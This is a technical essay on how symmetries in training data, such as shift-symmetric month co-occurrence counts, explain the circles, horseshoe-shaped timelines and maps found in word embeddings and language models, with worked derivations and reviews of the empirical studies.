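# Symmetry and data-structure explanations of representation geometry in neural networks

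## Representations, symmetry and the kind of explanation at issue

A neural network turns each of its inputs into lists of numbers, and in trained networks those lists often form regular shapes. The lists for the twelve months lie near a circle, the lists for historical years lie along a curve, and a simple formula can recover a map from the lists for cities. Networks that recognise images contain sets of edge detectors that look like rotated copies of one another. A symmetry explanation derives such a shape from a regularity in the training data, usually that some statistic stays the same when the items are shifted, rotated or swapped. The wider term "data-structure explanation" also covers regularities that involve no shift or rotation. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) studies one such regularity, in which how often two words occur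 together depends on how far apart they are in a family tree of concepts.

Researchers in machine learning, psychology and neuroscience treat these shapes as evidence about what a network computes. The strength of that evidence depends on what produces the shapes.

### From an input to a vector

A representation is the vector, or ordered list of numbers, that stands for an input inside a network. For an image, the input is a list of pixel brightnesses. In the simplest design, each unit (or "neuron") in the first layer multiplies each brightness by a separate weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. The outputs of all the units in a layer form the image's representation at that layer and serve as inputs to the next. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss,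 a measure of error.

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding table supplies a vector for each token. Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe stop there. They produce static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, learned from which words occur near each other.

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, passes the embedding vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a further layer that works on each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues define the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A last step converts the final vector into a probability for every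 possible next token.

A language model therefore has a separate vector for "May" at every layer and in every context, and the researcher has to choose among them. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, gave Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, the prompt "The month of the year is" followed by the name of a month. They recorded the 2,304 numbers in the residual stream at the last token after each of the model's 26 blocks. In a static embedding, the vector for "May" is out of place because the word is also a verb. A suitable prompt removes this ambiguity.

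### Measuring the geometry

Representation geometry means the distances and angles among a set of representations. The standard way to record it is the Gram matrix, a square table with one row and one column per input. Each entry is the inner product of two representations, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The inner product of a representation with itself is its squared length, so the table determines every distance and angle in the set.

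Rotating all the vectors together does not change their Gram matrix. This makes the Gram matrix suitable for describing transformer representations, because the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that act on it, without changing the model's behaviour.

The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most after their mean is subtracted. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. Published plots of circles and curves usually show the vectors' coordinates along the first two or three components. The full set of coordinates recovers the Gram matrix of the centred vectors exactly, but the first two can leave out much of the geometry, so a loop in a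 two-dimensional plot may be the projection of a curve that also bends in other dimensions.

A linear probe is a linear model that predicts some quantity, such as latitude, from a representation. It multiplies each number in the vector by a coefficient and adds the results. The researcher fits the coefficients on some items and tests them on others, because a probe with enough coefficients can fit any training data. When Karkada and colleagues fitted probes to the word vectors of 60 years between 1900 and 2020, the training error vanished once the probe used about 60 dimensions, and the error on the remaining years peaked at the same point. Success on held-out items shows that a linear model can recover the quantity from the representation, but it does not show whether the network uses that quantity.

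### Symmetries and groups

A symmetry is a transformation that leaves some property of an object unchanged. Mathematicians collect such transformations into groups. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines a group as a set with a rule for combining any two members into another member. The rule must be associative, meaning that when three members are combined in a given order, it doesn't matter which adjacent pair is combined first. The set must also contain an identity, which leaves any member it is combined with unchanged, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it.

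Shifting the months by one sends January to February and December to January. Repeating the step gives shifts by two, three and so on, until a shift by twelve returns every month to where it started. These twelve shifts form a group, in which a shift by seven undoes a shift by five and the order of the shifts does not matter. Rotations of an image also form a group, with four members for quarter turns alone and infinitely many for all angles. Adding mirror flips makes a larger group in which order does matter, because a flip followed by a quarter turn gives a different picture from a quarter turn followed by a flip.

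A function f is invariant under a group if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged, so that f(g·x) = f(x) for every member g. A network that labels a photograph "cat" however the photograph is rotated has an output that is invariant under rotation. A function is equivariant if transforming the input transforms the output in a corresponding way, so that f(g·x) = g·f(x), where g may act differently on the output than on the input. A network that traces the cat's outline should be equivariant, because rotating the photograph should rotate the outline. Internal representations can be equivariant too. If a quarter turn of the input moves activity from horizontal-edge detectors to vertical-edge detectors, the layer is equivariant even though no single detector is invariant.

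(Group theorists use the word "representation" for something else, a rule that assigns a matrix to each member of a group. Papers on this subject often contain both senses.)

### Data, function and parameters

"Symmetry in neural networks" can refer to quite different things, and arguments go wrong when they slide from one to another.

A data distribution has a symmetry if transforming the items leaves their probabilities, or some statistic of them, unchanged. For example, January and February occur together in ordinary text about as often as November and December, and aerial photographs are equally likely to have any orientation. Real data have such symmetries only approximately.

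The network's function, meaning its map from inputs to outputs, may or may not share the symmetry of the data. A network trained on aerial photographs, which have no standard orientation, can still give the wrong output when one is rotated by 90 degrees. Conversely, an engineer can build rotation invariance into a network whose training images all have an obvious top and bottom.

The parameters have symmetries that do not depend on the data. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with all the weights into and out of them, leaves the network's function unchanged. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) attributes this to equivariance. The same nonlinearity is applied to every unit, so permuting the units before applying it gives the same result as permuting them afterwards. With ReLU, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out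 of it also leaves the function unchanged.

Rescaling units changes the Gram matrix, although swapping them does not. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, proved that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of parameter symmetries changes representations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. For example, a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero does not affect the output but still contributes to the Gram matrix. They also trained very small networks on XOR, the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and compared enlarged versions of them. Gram matrices could be nearly uncorrelated between networks with exactly the same function and highly correlated between networks with different functions.

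So what a network computes does not fully explain why it represents something as a circle, because many other geometries would support the same computation. The explanation must also include what selects the circle. Theiss and colleagues also identify conditions under which a preference for small weights determines the geometry, and each feature's prominence in it then reflects that feature's contribution to the function.

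### Where the idea came from

The idea that data statistics shape internal codes is older than deep learning. In 1961 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that sensory systems recode their input to reduce redundancy, a hypothesis known as efficient coding. Natural images are highly redundant, and their statistics are roughly stationary, meaning that the correlation between two pixels depends on their separation and hardly at all on their position in the image. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that learning a sparse code for natural images produces edge detectors like those in the visual cortex. Convolutional networks also develop edge-selective units. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists this parallel among the predictions from neuroscience that hold suspiciously well.

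The skip-gram method in word2vec raises the inner product of a word's vector and a context vector when the two words occur near each other, and lowers it for randomly drawn pairs. In 2014, Levy and Goldberg's *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* showed that this training in effect approximates a table with a row for every word and a column for every context word. Each cell holds the pair's pointwise mutual information minus a constant. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of how often two words occur together relative to how often they would by chance. The approximation is the product of two much narrower tables, one of word vectors and one of context vectors. The factorization is implicit because training never constructs the full table.

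The match is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce every cell. With fewer, the method produces an approximation that favours frequent pairs. In Levy and Goldberg's test on English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, trained vectors of 1,000 dimensions still fell 6 to 7 per cent short of the best possible value of the objective. But the method extracts only pair counts from billions of words, so any regular shape in the vectors must still come from those counts or from the fitting procedure.

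*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues, 2025) uses this route to explain why "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". In its model, words differ in a few yes-or-no attributes, and the dominant patterns in the co-occurrence table correspond to those attributes.

Meanwhile, researchers were finding shapes in much larger models. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reported wave-like features in networks trained on modular addition. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark then used linear probes to decode places and dates from language models. Joshua Engels and colleagues found circular representations of weekdays and months, and by 2026 researchers had reported a sphere of celestial objects. These were observations, without a general explanation of why the shapes appeared.

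### The pattern of explanation

The explanation starts from a symmetry in the data. The training objective depends on the data only through certain statistics, which share that symmetry. Under certain conditions, including that the architecture and the optimizer do not interfere, the Gram matrix of the best solution must share it too, and only certain shapes have such a Gram matrix. For example, shift symmetry in the counts for months leads to a circle. The symmetry only partly determines the geometry. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) show in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* that, for word embeddings, the symmetry group fixes which component shapes are available, while the numbers in the particular corpus determine how large each one is.

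The same reasoning applies to an idealised form of next-token prediction. *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (Du, He and Su, 2026) considers prompts such as "Starting on Monday, when will you finish the project?" and the six variants for the other days of the week. If the distribution of answers shifts along with the day in the question, the optimal last-layer vectors have a Gram matrix whose entries depend only on the number of days between two items. If the possible answers are fully interchangeable, like three colours that different people might prefer, the symmetry group contains every permutation and the output vectors spread out at equal angles.

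Their proof treats the last-layer vectors as free variables and leaves out the network that produces them, so it shows what the objective favours, which a real network may not reach. Du and colleagues did find approximate versions of both patterns in open-weight models.

### Rival sources of geometry

Simon and colleagues list the ingredients of a deep learning system as architecture, data, task and learning rule. Besides the data, each of the other three can affect the geometry in its own way.

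Architecture is the most obvious source of symmetry in a representation. A convolutional layer applies the same detector at every position, so shifting the image shifts the activity, whatever the training images contain. We therefore learn nothing about the data from finding this translation equivariance in a trained network.

The learning rule, which includes the starting weights, can matter just as much. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units is trained to reproduce the output of a network with three. With the output scaled by 0.1, the hidden weights grow and cluster around the three target directions. With a scale of 30, they barely move, although the loss still falls. The geometry of word vectors can also depend on the starting weights. If words and contexts have separate tables, stretching all the word vectors in some direction and compensating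 in the context vectors leaves the objective unchanged, so a circle and an ellipse are equally good solutions. Karkada and colleagues remove this ambiguity by assuming a special initialisation in which one table starts as a rotated copy of the other.

Tokenizers also produce geometry, though of a less interesting kind. Gemma 2 2B splits numbers into single digits, so its vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar. The leading component of its vectors for the US states, the direction in which they varied most, separated out two-token names such as West Virginia and New York and had nothing to do with geography. Karkada and colleagues left that component out of their maps, which seems fair.

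The most serious rival explanation is probably that a network forms a circle because it helps with the task. A circle is useful for calculations that wrap around, such as finding the month five months after November. But static embeddings also contain the month circle, and they do no calendar arithmetic. The task is therefore not necessary for a circle to form, though it could still strengthen or reshape one in a language model.

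If models trained in different ways learn similar representations, that would suggest the similarity comes from the data, which is what the models most plausibly have in common. Simon and colleagues collect considerable evidence of such similarity across architectures and objectives, and even between vision and language models. They also cite work from 2026 in which the apparent convergence depended crucially on how similarity was measured.

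## Months of the year: deriving a circle from word counts

The twelve months are probably the simplest case in which researchers have derived the shape of a network's representations from its training data. The months repeat in a fixed order, and even static embeddings arrange them in a circle. Engels and colleagues found the circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that some models use it for calendar arithmetic. To explain why the circle appears, Karkada and colleagues combined a result about what word-embedding models learn with a short piece of algebra about symmetric tables.

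### The table behind the vectors

Let P(i,j) be the probability of finding words i and j within a few words of each other. If the two words were unrelated, this would equal P(i)P(j), the product of their separate frequencies. The normalised co-occurrence matrix, M*, is a table that records the difference between these two numbers, divided by their average:

M*(i,j) = [P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)]

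An entry of 0 in M* means that a pair occurs together exactly as often as expected by chance. A pair three times as common as chance has an entry of 1, and a pair that never occurs together has −2, the lowest possible value. For pairs not too far from chance, M* is almost the same as pointwise mutual information, which Levy and Goldberg identified as word2vec's target. A pair twice as common as chance scores 0.67 on M* and 0.69 on pointwise mutual information. The two measures differ for rare pairs, because the pointwise mutual information of a pair that never occurs together is minus infinity. Such pairs dominate a least-squares fit to the table of pointwise mutual information.

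Word vectors have far too few dimensions to reproduce the whole table, so one needs to know which approximation training finds. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered this for a simplified version of word2vec. In the word2vec loss, the term that favours a large inner product x for a pair has weight P(i,j), and the term that favours a small one has weight P(i)P(j). Both terms are logarithmic. If we replace each with the parabola that matches it near x = 0, the loss for the pair becomes, apart from constants,

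¼[P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)]x² − [P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)]x

The slope of this expression is zero when x = M*(i,j). Training therefore pulls every inner product towards the matching entry of M*, and the total loss is a weighted sum of squared errors.

If all pairs have equal weight, standard linear algebra gives the best solution. An eigenvector of M* is a list of numbers, one per word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by M*. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue, λ. The best embedding in d dimensions uses the d eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues, one per dimension. A word's coordinate in each dimension is √λ times its entry in that eigenvector. Starting from very small weights, gradient descent learns these eigenvectors one at a time, beginning with the largest eigenvalue, so stopping early has much the same effect as using fewer dimensions.

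The theory assumes equal weights, whereas word2vec gives common pairs more weight, although it also discards many occurrences of common words, which pushes the weights closer together. For arbitrary weights, the problem is computationally intractable and has no formula for the answer. The theory also uses a single table for words and contexts, while word2vec uses two. These simplifications seem to make little difference to performance. With 10,000 words, 200 dimensions and two billion tokens of Wikipedia, Karkada, Simon and colleagues found that word2vec solved 68.0 per cent of a standard set of analogies. Vectors computed directly from the eigenvectors of M* solved 66.3 per cent, and vectors computed in the same way from pointwise mutual information solved 8.4 per cent.

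### From shift symmetry to waves

The part of M* that covers the months is a table with twelve rows and twelve columns. Suppose that each entry depends only on d, how many months apart the two months are around the year, so that January with March has the same entry as June with August. The function C(d) that gives the entry for each separation is called the kernel. The table is then circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front.

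All symmetric circulant tables of the same size share a set of eigenvectors, whatever numbers they contain. To see why, assign to month m the number cos(2πkm/12), a wave that completes k cycles in a year, and multiply this list by the table. The result for month m is a sum over all the other months, each contributing its wave value times C(d). The month d steps earlier and the month d steps later have the same C(d), so together they contribute

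C(d)[cos(2πk(m−d)/12) + cos(2πk(m+d)/12)] = 2C(d) cos(2πkd/12) cos(2πkm/12)

The last factor is the original wave at month m, and the rest does not depend on m. Multiplying by the table therefore returns the same wave, multiplied by

λₖ = C(0) + C(1) cos(2πk/12) + C(2) cos(4πk/12) + … + C(11) cos(22πk/12)

The same argument works for sine waves. Together, the cosines and sines are the Fourier modes of the year. For k = 0 the wave is constant, for each k from 1 to 5 there is a cosine and a sine with the same eigenvalue, and for k = 6 the wave alternates between 1 and −1. That makes twelve linearly independent eigenvectors, the most a table of this size can have.

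Subtracting the mean vector, as Storan and colleagues show in a two-line proof, removes the constant mode and changes nothing else, because every other wave already sums to zero over the year. If the vectors have enough dimensions and no eigenvalue is negative, the remaining coordinates of month m are

√(2/12) × [√λ₁ cos(2πm/12), √λ₁ sin(2πm/12), √λ₂ cos(4πm/12), √λ₂ sin(4πm/12), …]

and so on up to k = 5, plus a single alternating coordinate of size √(λ₆/12). The first pair of coordinates puts the months on a circle at intervals of 30 degrees. The second pair also gives a circle, but with steps of 60 degrees, so it goes round twice a year and January lands on top of July. The complete shape can occupy eleven dimensions.

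### Four seasons by hand

The calculation is shorter with four seasons instead of twelve months. Suppose the M* entry for a season is 1 with itself, 0.4 with each neighbour and 0.1 with the opposite season. The constant wave has eigenvalue 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.9. The once-a-year cosine, which takes the values 1, 0, −1, 0, has eigenvalue 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the sine has the same eigenvalue. The alternating wave has eigenvalue 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3.

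Centring removes the constant wave, leaving a circle of radius √(2/4) × √0.9 ≈ 0.67 and an alternating height of √(1/4) × √0.3 ≈ 0.27.

| Season | Cosine coordinate | Sine coordinate | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Spring | 0 | 0.67 | −0.27 |
| Summer | −0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Autumn | 0 | −0.67 | −0.27 |

The seasons lie on a circle when seen from above. Winter and summer are higher than spring and autumn, so the points lie on a saddle. For the months, the third coordinate rises and falls twice a year, so three-dimensional plots show a smoother saddle, which researchers call a Pringle, after the crisp.

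If we exchange the 0.4 and the 0.1, each season occurs more often with its opposite than with its neighbours. The table keeps its shift symmetry and eigenvectors, but the once-a-year waves now have eigenvalues of 0.6, and the alternating wave has an eigenvalue of 1.2. The first principal component therefore separates winter and summer from spring and autumn, and a plot of the first two components no longer shows the seasons in calendar order around a ring.

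The kernel, not the symmetry, therefore determines which wave carries the most variance. A plot of the top two principal components shows a circle only when that wave is the slowest one.

### Why the slow waves are the large ones

In a slow wave, neighbouring months have similar values, and in a fast wave they tend to cancel. If nearby months occur together more often than distant ones, and the kernel falls off smoothly, the slow waves get the larger eigenvalues. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential decay describes the month counts in Wikipedia well. They measure time so that a year has length 2, and write σ for the distance over which the kernel falls by a factor of e. Since the year repeats, "April" near "January" could refer to this January or to next January, so they add up the exponentials for every year. With many evenly spaced items, the squared amplitude of the nth wave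 is

aₙ² = 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)

Here aₙ² replaces the eigenvalue λₙ in the embedding formula. If σ is 0.5 (three months), the first three values are 0.29, 0.09 and 0.04.

The amplitudes fall off rather slowly. However large σ is, a₂² is always more than a quarter of a₁², so the twice-a-year circle is always more than half as wide as the once-a-year circle. (For exactly twelve items the smallest possible ratio is about 0.27 instead of a quarter.)

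### Wikipedia, Gemma and the word "May"

Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles, which contain 2.72 billion tokens, using a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They included pairs up to 16 words apart and gave closer pairs more weight. The month part of M* is visibly close to circulant, and the exponential kernel fits it well except on the diagonal, where each month is paired with itself. They argue that this exception is harmless because changing the diagonal by a constant adds the same amount to every eigenvalue and so preserves their order. The shift does preserve the order, but it also changes the ratios between the eigenvalues, and therefore the relative widths of the circles.

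The predicted shape and Gram matrix closely resemble those of the Wikipedia vectors and Gemma 2 2B, but the overall scale usually does not match. One reason is that M* for Wikipedia has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, while the simple form of the proof assumes no negative eigenvalues. A more general version, with separate tables for words and contexts, uses the absolute values of the eigenvalues. It keeps the same waves but requires a kernel computed from the entire vocabulary.

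A better test uses the 365 dates of the year. Karkada and colleagues treated each date, such as "January 1", as one word. If two coordinates are waves of different frequencies, plotting one against the other should give a looping figure called a Lissajous curve. The dates follow these curves closely, which is less likely to happen by accident than a ring of twelve points.

The Wikipedia vectors were computed from the eigenvectors of M*, not by running word2vec, so the agreement shows only that the counts are nearly symmetric and nearly exponential. The further claim that ordinary training would produce the same vectors rests on the 2025 comparison with word2vec.

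Storan and colleagues repeated the month analysis on text8, a standard 17-million-word extract from Wikipedia. They estimated the kernel by averaging the entries of M* over all pairs of months with the same separation. These averages accounted for 87 per cent of the variance in the individual entries. Exact symmetry would make the eigenvalues come in equal pairs. The measured pairs were only roughly equal, at 2.17 and 1.59 for the once-a-year waves and 0.88 and 0.76 for the twice-a-year waves. The median step was 31 degrees around the first circle, against a predicted 30, and 66 degrees around the second, against a predicted 60.

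In the first four components, after each predicted circle was rotated to fit, the average cosine of the angle between the predicted and measured vectors for each month was 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. With the month labels shuffled, the average was 0.35. It was above zero because rotating to fit produces some agreement even when the labels are wrong. The kernel came from the same counts as the vectors, so this tests how well symmetry describes one set of data, not how well it predicts results for new text.

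The word "may" disrupts the symmetry among the months because it is mostly used as a verb. It occurs 19,115 times in text8, about six times as often as other months, and these extra occurrences distort its entries in M*. Storan and colleagues kept an occurrence only if a number came just before it, two numbers followed it, or another month stood next to it. That left 3,129 occurrences, in line with the other months, and raised the average cosine from 0.90 to 0.96. The theory predicts a change in this direction. However, the filter favours uses of "May" beside other months, which could inflate its co-occurrence counts with them.

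Karkada and colleagues left May out when they computed the principal components of the Wikipedia vectors. In Gemma, when the prompt identifies "May" as a month, the distortion disappears gradually across layers, a process which the theory does not model.

### Deleting the month counts

The explanation so far derives the months' vectors from the months' counts with one another. Karkada and colleagues also tried removing those counts. In the table for all 25,000 words, they set every entry for a pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together exactly as often as chance predicts, and left the months' entries with all other words unchanged. (Deleting every sentence that mentions two months would be slightly different, since it would also change the months' counts with other words.) They then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors from the altered table.

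The months, again without May, still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products came close to the original values of the erased entries.

This result depends on compression. In the idealised theory, an embedding with enough dimensions to reproduce the edited table would also reproduce the zeros, and there would be no circle. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the embedding can keep only the dominant patterns in the table, and those patterns fill in the missing month entries. Similarly, an embedding can still complete "king" minus "queen" plus "woman" with "man" after every sentence containing both "king" and "queen" is removed. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* also attributes this to a small number of dominant patterns.

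### A hidden season

Which pattern could restore the months? Karkada and colleagues suggest that it is the time of year itself. Many words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. In their model every seasonal word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)[1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where g is a bump that is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. The time of year is a latent variable, meaning one that influences the text without appearing in the counts. Suppose also that two words are independent once we know the time of year. To get their joint probability, multiply the two expressions and average over t. The terms with a single g vanish, since g averages zero, and the result is

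P(i,j) = P(i)P(j)[1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K(tᵢ − tⱼ) is the average of the product of the two bumps. For example, let g be a cosine wave of height 0.5. Two words with the same favourite time then occur together 12.5 per cent more often than chance, and two words at opposite times of the year 12.5 per cent less often.

K depends only on the separation between the two favourite times, so the shift symmetry is now a result instead of an assumption. The result still depends on the model giving every word the same bump and spreading the favourite times evenly over the year. Real vocabulary is presumably less even, with more words for Christmas than for mid-March, and this unevenness would distort the circle.

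The model also explains why the deletion has so little effect. With N seasonal words, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to N, because each word adds a term to the sum, and the gaps between different eigenvalues grow at the same rate. The deletion changes only the 144 entries of the month table, however large N becomes. No entry of M* exceeds 2 in size, so the deletion can move any eigenvalue by at most 24. A standard theorem bounds the rotation of the eigenvectors by the size of the change relative to the gap. This ratio goes to zero as N grows, so the leading eigenvectors, including their month components, barely change when N is large.

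Other kinds of meaning need not disrupt the circle. Karkada and colleagues worked out a version in which words also differ in yes-or-no attributes such as gender. If season and attributes each multiply the co-occurrence probability independently, the logarithms of their effects add, and the seasonal patterns occupy dimensions at right angles to those of the attribute patterns.

The researchers also tested the idea on small tables. With the month entries still at zero, ten seasonal words and the twelve months were enough to recover the circle. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough, as expected of words with no season. With the hundred most seasonal words, the reconstruction was very good, and the error shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of helper words. Randomly chosen words also helped, but the reconstruction improved more slowly as they were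 added. The small tables are somewhat weaker evidence than the 25,000-word table, for which no words were selected by season. For the small tables, the researchers already knew the order of the months and picked the words whose association with the months most strongly followed a yearly wave.

The months' symmetric counts predict the circle well, but the circle can remain after those counts are deleted, which changes what we should regard as its source. On the latent-season account, the counts and the circle both result from how writing changes with the seasons, and the circle draws on thousands of words that are not months.

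### From word vectors to language models

The proofs cover only word embeddings. Language models learn from whole passages, and nobody has shown that their training must reproduce the eigenvectors of M*, so the case for extending the theory to them is empirical. Karkada and colleagues point to earlier findings that language models learn simple correlations between tokens before more complicated ones, which would let pair counts influence the geometry early in training.

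A second successful prediction makes the extension more believable. In the family trees studied in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, swapping the two branches below any node leaves M* unchanged. The eigenvectors then split the tree from coarse to fine, for example separating animals from plants and then birds from fish. The paper reports this pattern both in vectors computed from M* and in Gemma 2B's unembeddings, the vectors that the model uses to score possible next tokens. Because this geometry is very different from a circle, finding it in both places is evidence that the method works for more than the months.

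But periodic patterns in the word counts may not fully determine a language model's geometry. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a study of how models represent numbers, found periodic components in all the language models it examined. Whether the geometry also let a linear model sort the numbers into classes depended on the data, architecture, tokenizer and optimizer.

Even if points form a circle, the positions between them may not mean anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved the weekday representation in Llama-3.1-8B around its circle in equal steps. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as though there were seven separate states. The embedding formula is compatible with this result because it assigns positions only to words, and no word lies halfway between Monday and Tuesday.

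## Historical years and places: timelines and maps read from text-trained models

The months of the year form a cycle, but a timeline has a first and a last year, and a map has edges. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a timeline and a map from the Llama-2 language models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six datasets. Three list places, with 39,585 around the world, about 30,000 in the United States and about 20,000 in New York City. The other three list 37,539 historical figures with their years of death, 31,321 songs, films and books with their release dates, and 28,389 newspaper headlines with their publication dates. They ran each entry through the model, recorded the residual stream at the last token, and fitted linear probes by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. They scored the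 probes on held-out entries by R², the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean.

| Names | R², 7 billion parameters | R², 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
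| Historical figures | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 |

These figures come from a layer 60 per cent of the way through each model. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have learned the "basic ingredients of a world model", meaning a coherent model of the reality behind the text rather than a huge collection of correlations, though they added that a map is not yet a causal model.

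Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan had already recovered the relative locations of cities from text in 2009, using latent semantic analysis, an early way of computing word vectors from counts. In 2021 Bastien Liétard and colleagues found that three transformers, including GPT-2, were no better than word2vec at predicting the coordinates of cities. Gurnee and Tegmark replied that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities, with fairly weak correlations, and that the transformers in the 2021 study were tiny compared with theirs. But if word counts contain a map, it should be possible to derive timelines and maps from the same theory as the month circle.

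### A timeline with two ends

Shifting every year on a timeline by one pushes the last year off the end, so the table of year counts is not circulant, even if each entry depends only on how far apart the two years are. The derivation for months therefore does not apply.

Karkada and colleagues solved the problem for an exponential kernel, e^(−d/σ), on a timeline that runs from −1 to 1 and contains very many years. An eigenvector is now a function φ(x), and multiplying it by the table becomes an integral over all the years y:

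λφ(x) = ∫ e^(−|x−y|/σ) φ(y) dy

Differentiating the exponential twice gives back the same exponential, apart from a spike at x = y. The integral equation therefore turns into φ″ = −k²φ, the equation of a vibrating string, whose solutions are again sines and cosines. On a circle, k has to give a whole number of cycles. On a timeline, the conditions at the two ends fix it instead. For the sine waves the condition is

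tan k = −σk

Subtracting the mean vector, which made no difference to the month waves, shifts each cosine by a constant and changes its condition to

tan k = k / [1 + σ(1 + σ)k²]

The squared amplitude is 2σ/(1 + σ²k²), the same formula as for the months.

Suppose the timeline runs from 1700 to 2020 and σ is 80 years, or 0.5 in these units. Solving the two conditions gives the following waves.

| Wave | Cycles between 1700 and 2020 | Squared amplitude |
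|---|---|---|
| First sine | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| First cosine | 1.11 | 0.25 |
| Second sine | 1.62 | 0.13 |
| Second cosine | 2.06 | 0.09 |

The frequencies are not whole numbers, and no sine has the same frequency as a cosine any more. For any σ, the first sine completes between half a cycle and one cycle, so it always turns back before the ends. In this example it peaks around 1970 and by 2020 has fallen to its value in about 1920, so the first principal component is not a timeline. The second component separates 1920 from 2020, and the two together trace an open loop, or horseshoe, with its tips curling inwards.

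The later waves add smaller and faster bends, which researchers who saw them in language models called ripples. Plotting any component against any other should give a Lissajous curve, as it did for the dates of the year, but with these fractional frequencies. Karkada and colleagues found such curves in the Wikipedia vectors for the years 1700 to 2020, and an open, bending curve in Gemma 2 2B. The Wikipedia curves have kinks at the two world wars, where the symmetry fails. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that the counts for those years depend on more than how far apart the years are.

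### Reading a year off the waves

If the vectors contain only waves, it may seem odd that a linear probe can recover the year itself. The probe's output is a weighted sum of waves, and a sum of enough waves can approximate a straight line. On the interval from −1 to 1,

x = (2/π)[sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …]

The first wave accounts for 6/π², or 61 per cent, of the variance of x, and the nth wave for 1/n² times as much. Stopping after R waves leaves an error of roughly 0.61/R. (The error here is the squared error divided by the variance, which is 1 − R² in the notation of the probing studies.)

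If the largest components are the lowest-frequency waves, a probe on the first r components can use every wave up to some maximum frequency. On a line, r grows in proportion to that frequency. On a map, r grows with its square, because waves run in every direction. But only waves that run due north–south help with latitude, and only due east–west waves help with longitude. Karkada and colleagues proved that in D dimensions the error falls at least as fast as r^(−1/D). By their formula, the error with 100 components is at most about 1 per cent for a line and 12 per cent for a map. This explains why a probe needs relatively few components to find a rough position and many more to make it precise.

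Their proof covers only continua that wrap around. There, x has to jump from 1 back to −1 where the ends meet, and smooth waves approximate a jump slowly. A timeline with ends has no jump. In the example above, the first sine alone accounts for 92 per cent of the variance of x, and the remaining error should shrink much faster than 1/r. But Karkada and colleagues report that the error of probes on the Wikipedia vectors for 1900 to 2020 followed the 1/r rate. This is a little puzzling, since their own theory of open timelines predicts a faster decrease. Noise in the real vectors may account for the difference.

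### Forty-eight states

States are unevenly spaced, so there is no formula for their waves. Karkada and colleagues instead built a table for the 48 contiguous US states in which each entry is 10e^(−d/20), where d is the distance between the centres of two states, measured roughly in degrees. They computed its eigenvectors numerically, coloured a map of the states by each one, and compared these maps with the principal components of Wikipedia word vectors, of a text-embedding model and of Gemma 2 2B.

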